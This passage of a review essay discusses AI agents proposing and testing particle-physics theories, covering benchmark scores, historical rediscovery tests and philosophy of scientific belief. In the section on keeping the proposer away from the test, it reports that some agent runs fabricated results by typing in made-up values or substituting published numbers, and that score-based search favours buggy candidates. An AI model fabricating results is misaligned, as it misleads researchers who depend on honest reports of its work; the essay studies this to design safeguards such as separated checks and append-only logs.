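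Faroughy and colleagues scored the answers so that a perfect match gets 0 and a histogram of zeros gets 1. They set the passing mark at 0.33, the worst score on any task when a physicist supervised Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5's average score over repeated runs beat that mark on three of the ten tasks, and the average for Opus 4.7 working alone beat it on two.

The agents predicted the shape of a histogram much better than the total number of events. On one task, Opus 4.7 got the shape almost exactly right, with an error of 0.04, but predicted on average about twelve times too many events. Agents often made this kind of mistake when converting a simulation into a real event count, for example by using the collision probability for the wrong particle mass. In the worked example, an error this large would turn a prediction of 80 extra photon pairs into one of nearly 1,000, and a correct theory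 would fail the test.

Stronger models have come out since these tests, so the scores probably understate what agents can do now. The benchmark is still useful for deciding which agents to trust. Before an agent calculates an opaque theory's prediction, it should reproduce the published event counts for several known theories in the same search, a check that the FERMIACC lacked.

### Keeping the proposer away from the test

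Even an excellent agent should not test its own theory. Training and search both favour candidates with high scores, including those that score well because of a mistake in the scoring. Suppose one candidate in a trillion is a good theory, while one in a million scores well because of a bug in the simulation. A search that selects only by score will find about a million bad candidates for every good one, even if the agent isn't trying to cheat.

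Agents sometimes cheat more directly. Faroughy and colleagues had another language model inspect 364 runs, and it classed 6% as fabricated. In some of these, the agent's simulation had selected no events, so the agent based its answer on published numbers. In others, the agent typed in made-up values. Most of the fabrications came from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 almost always submitted the results of a real calculation. The inspector, Claude Opus 4.6, is closely related to some of the models it judged, so it may have missed mistakes that they share.

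The answer key can also be wrong, as the Yale audit of physics questions showed. A system trained against a faulty key would learn to reproduce the key's mistakes.

The language model that proposes a theory shouldn't choose the data, the cuts, the simulation software or when the experiment stops collecting data. Physicists should also calculate the final prediction with a different program from the one used in the search.

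*SMEFT-Pheno-Agent* (Guo, Wang and Yang, 2026) describes software that enforces part of this separation. A language model helps set up a collider study, but it can't change the physical settings once the user has approved them. Established programs do all the calculations, and an append-only log records every step, including failed attempts. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the software's final audit can show the study ran as planned, but not that the theory or the statistical method is valid.

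### Searches for unusual collisions

Physicists can also look for new effects without a theory to test. In 2024 ATLAS published a search that used an autoencoder, a network that compresses a description of each collision into a few numbers and then reconstructs the description from them. The network learns to do this well for ordinary collisions, so a large reconstruction error means a collision is unusual. ATLAS selected the most unusual collisions and looked for peaks in nine mass distributions.

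The search found no significant deviation from the Standard Model. CMS later compared several methods of this kind in a search for unusual pairs of jets and also found nothing significant. According to Malone, no such search had found a new particle as of July 2026.

Language-model agents can now develop these methods themselves. Moreno and colleagues describe work by Sascha Diefenbacher and others in which agents searched simulated collisions for hidden signals and developed methods comparable to the best human ones. Semafor's *CERN scientists use AI to reevaluate physics theories* (2026) reports hopes that AI at CERN will lead to theories nobody has imagined.

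But an unusual collision isn't evidence for any particular theory. Detector faults and rare Standard Model processes also look unusual. If physicists write a theory after seeing the events, they still need new data to test it. A search like this would be most useful for testing an opaque theory that had already predicted what kind of unusual events would appear.

### Tests on history

Experiments take a long time, so researchers would like to know beforehand whether a system proposes good theories. One way to find out is to train a model only on text from before a certain date and see if it can work out what scientists discovered afterwards. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind suggested a cut-off of 1911, four years before Einstein completed general relativity. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar test of whether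 an AI system can independently rediscover known breakthroughs.

A good test should require a numerical prediction. In 1911 Einstein predicted that the Sun would bend passing starlight by 0.83 arcseconds. General relativity gives 1.75, and observations of a solar eclipse in 1919 supported the larger value. A model that answers 0.83 may be repeating its training text, while one that derives 1.75 has either produced something close to general relativity or had access to the answer.

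The Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (2026), describes an early attempt by Michael Hla, an independent researcher, who hoped to get quantum mechanics and both of Einstein's theories of relativity from a model trained on text from before 1900. The prompts for the model, called Machina Mirabilis, described phenomena such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of photons, but it didn't develop the idea. It mostly failed, and much of the time it imitated the language of old physics texts without connecting the phenomena.

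*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a larger model, talkie, trained on text from before 1931. It has 13 billion parameters and, according to Willison's *Introducing talkie* (2026), learned from 260 billion tokens of English. Current models learn from far more text. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports that its model does about as well on a test of science questions as GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019. The failures of these models are therefore weak evidence about what a system as capable as today's best could do with the same knowledge.

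### How later knowledge leaks in

Old text is hard to separate from new text. Libraries misdate documents, and modern editions of old books often have new introductions. The Daily Pac (2026) reports that an earlier, smaller version of talkie contained information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal. The developers built a filter to detect phrases too modern for a document's supposed date, but the 13-billion-parameter version still contains some information about the Second World War. Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data* gives an example of talkie's output correctly dating Roosevelt's presidency from 1933.

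Teaching a model to answer questions can introduce later knowledge as well. *A Language Model from 1913* points out that GPT-1900, another model trained on old text, learned to hold conversations by training on answers written by modern language models. Those answers could contain modern ideas even if they mention no modern facts. The 1913 project instead used answers from historical sources.

Questions can also reveal too much of the answer. Hla's prompts included Einstein's thought experiment about a person in an accelerating lift, one of the main ideas behind general relativity. Choosing that image from everything known at the time was a large part of the discovery.

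Researchers can run a version of the test on an ordinary modern model if they disguise the problem, but this is harder than it looks. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gave a 20-billion-parameter model pairs of competing explanations from three historical episodes and two invented ones. The model had to choose the explanation that reinterpreted the physics, such as relativity instead of Lorentz's theory of the aether, a substance that was supposed to fill space.

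| Episode | Correct with the real names | Correct with the names replaced |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dark energy | 67% | 42% |
| Relativity | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals | 100% | 50% |
| Two invented episodes | 83% | 25% |
| All five | 87% | 48% |

Without the names, the model did no better overall than the 50% expected from guessing. Relativity was the exception because the expression (1 − v²)^(−1/2) is recognisable whatever the symbols are called. Names also helped with the invented episodes, which the model couldn't have read about, so the names must do more than identify a famous episode.

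Invented worlds with their own laws avoid most of these leaks, because no book describes them. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) recommends both invented worlds and historical tests. It argues that if AI systems pass these tests but still can't produce a new theory of the real world, the obstacle may be the present state of physics.

### The argument that language models can't make the jump

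Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can’t jump*, expects language models to fail at tests like these, for roughly the following reasons:

1. Einstein had too few relevant observations to find general relativity by generalising from data.
2. He couldn't have deduced its axioms either, because axioms are where deduction starts.
3. He must therefore have used abduction, which means inventing a new hypothesis that would explain the observations.
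4. Language models can generalise and deduce, but they have no mechanism for abduction.

The first three steps are plausible, and they fit the earlier point that collider data alone may not be enough to find a new theory. The fourth is much weaker. The FERMIACC invents hypotheses to explain excesses, which is a modest kind of abduction, though most of its ideas are variations on familiar ones. Science and Technology Daily also quotes Sendhil Mullainathan, one of the researchers behind the orbit experiment, on an AI system that disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős in May 2026. Mullainathan calls the result a genuine conceptual advance because the system introduced some small new abstractions, although it also combined ideas already in the literature.

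A system that rediscovered general relativity would show that a machine can find a deep theory from little data, but not that physicists can trust a theory they don't understand, because they already understand general relativity.

### Experiments designed by machines

The closest precedent for using a machine's idea before understanding it comes from experimental design. Leong (2026), in *AI Is Inventing Physics Experiments Humans Never Even Imagined*, recounts how Mario Krenn's research group got stuck on a problem in quantum optics and let a program search for a solution overnight. The program found a working set-up that seemed counterintuitive to the physicists.

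The program, called Melvin, combined components such as crystals, mirrors and beam splitters at random and calculated the photons' resulting quantum state. It kept any arrangement that produced the desired kind of entanglement, then removed unnecessary parts. Entanglement links measurements on separate particles more closely than classical physics allows. Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari later used a different program to design gravitational-wave detectors.

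| Design | Built? | Understood? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Set-up that entangles three photons in three levels each | Yes, in Vienna (results published in 2018) | Yes |
| Set-ups that entangle photons by making their possible paths overlap | Yes, by several groups | Yes; Krenn and colleagues turned the trick into a general method |
| About 50 gravitational-wave detectors (published in 2025) | No, only simulated | Some of them |

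Melvin's overlapping paths used an effect that physicists had demonstrated in 1991 but had not applied in this way. Krenn and colleagues understood the solution only after studying what the program had done. Adhikari's group also spent months on a detector design with an extra ring of light several kilometres long before connecting it to an old theoretical idea for reducing quantum noise.

In all these cases, the program calculated everything from accepted quantum mechanics, so physicists could check that a design should work before they knew why. It proposed a new arrangement of known parts, and nobody had to trust a new law of nature. Even a design that physicists can simulate may take decades and a great deal of money to test, as with the detectors.

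### From successful predictions to belief

Suppose an opaque theory passes the test in the worked example and then many others. The case for believing it goes like this:

1. The theory made many precise predictions that the Standard Model did not, and they came true.
2. If the theory were badly wrong about nature, this would be an extraordinary coincidence.
3. So the theory is probably at least approximately true.

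Philosophers call this the no-miracles argument, and people who accept it are scientific realists. Instrumentalists see a theory as a tool for making predictions, so for them success shows only that the tool works. Bas van Fraassen, who shares their caution, argued that the success of current theories is no surprise, because scientists have thrown away the unsuccessful ones. This explains well why a machine's theory fits the data used to select it. It doesn't explain why the theory would predict new measurements correctly, unless so many theories were tested on those measurements that some were bound to succeed by luck.

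Instrumentalists have a better argument from history. In 1818 Augustin Fresnel's wave theory of light implied that the shadow of a small disc should have a bright spot at its centre. Siméon Denis Poisson thought this absurd, but François Arago did the experiment and saw the spot. Yet physicists explained light as waves in an aether, which doesn't exist. The philosopher John Worrall replied that physicists kept Fresnel's equations after they abandoned the aether, so realists should believe a successful theory's mathematical structure but not its picture of the world.

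This reply suits an opaque theory quite well, because the equations may be all that people have. But later physicists could see which parts of the wave theory the successful predictions depended on, and drop the rest. With an opaque theory, physicists would have to remove one term at a time and check which predictions change, which a program could do without anyone understanding the terms.

Successful tests also support some uses of a theory much more strongly than others. If 30 independent predictions, chosen at random from some range of energies and processes, all come true, physicists can be 95% confident that the theory fails on fewer than about 10% of predictions in that range, because a theory that failed on 10% would pass all 30 tests only about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰). This calculation doesn't apply to predictions outside the range.

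Wilhelm Wien's 1896 formula for the light from a hot object seemed to work well until physicists measured longer wavelengths. For an object at 1,500 kelvin, its error is less than 1% at a wavelength of 2 micrometres, but at 10 micrometres it is 38% too low. Max Planck's formula of 1900 works at both. Accurate measurements near 2 micrometres, however many, would not have revealed how badly Wien's formula fails at 10.

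A realist and an instrumentalist could therefore use an opaque theory inside the range where it has passed its tests, but they would disagree about predictions far outside it. The instrumentalist's caution seems right, because physicists' best reason for trusting an extrapolation is usually that they understand why the theory should still hold. Without that understanding, they could extend the range in small steps and test each one. They could also compare theories that different systems found independently. Where those theories disagree, at least one extrapolation is wrong, so a new measurement there would be especially useful.

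### Expensive machines and long waits

Small steps are not always possible in particle physics, because the next energy range may need a new collider. Physicists found the Higgs boson 48 years after Peter Higgs predicted it in 1964. The FCC-ee, the collider that would give Albert richer data, would cost roughly 15 billion Swiss francs and could not start before the 2040s. If testing a theory requires such a machine, the theory's program has to keep working for decades, and someone other than the company that trained the model should hold a copy.

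More data from an existing machine can help, but only slowly. Going from 2 sigma to 5 sigma takes 6.25 times as much data. With ten times the data, a real effect that now stands at 1.6 sigma would typically reach 5.

Repeating a measurement can also become impossible. ATLAS and CMS can check each other's results at the LHC, but CDF's high value for the W mass came from data taken at a collider that closed in 2011.

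If language models write thousands of theories and only a few experiments are available, physicists will have to choose which theories to test first. They could start with those whose predictions differ greatly from the Standard Model's and can be tested with existing equipment. Some of these tests might not need new collisions. Using ALEPH's archived data, JFC measured how quarks and gluons radiate inside jets in a way that, as far as Moreno and colleagues know, nobody had done before for electron-positron collisions. They present it as a candidate result for others to verify, but it shows that old data can yield measurements that no model has been trained on. Physicists could test an opaque theory by using it to predict such a measurement before anyone makes it.
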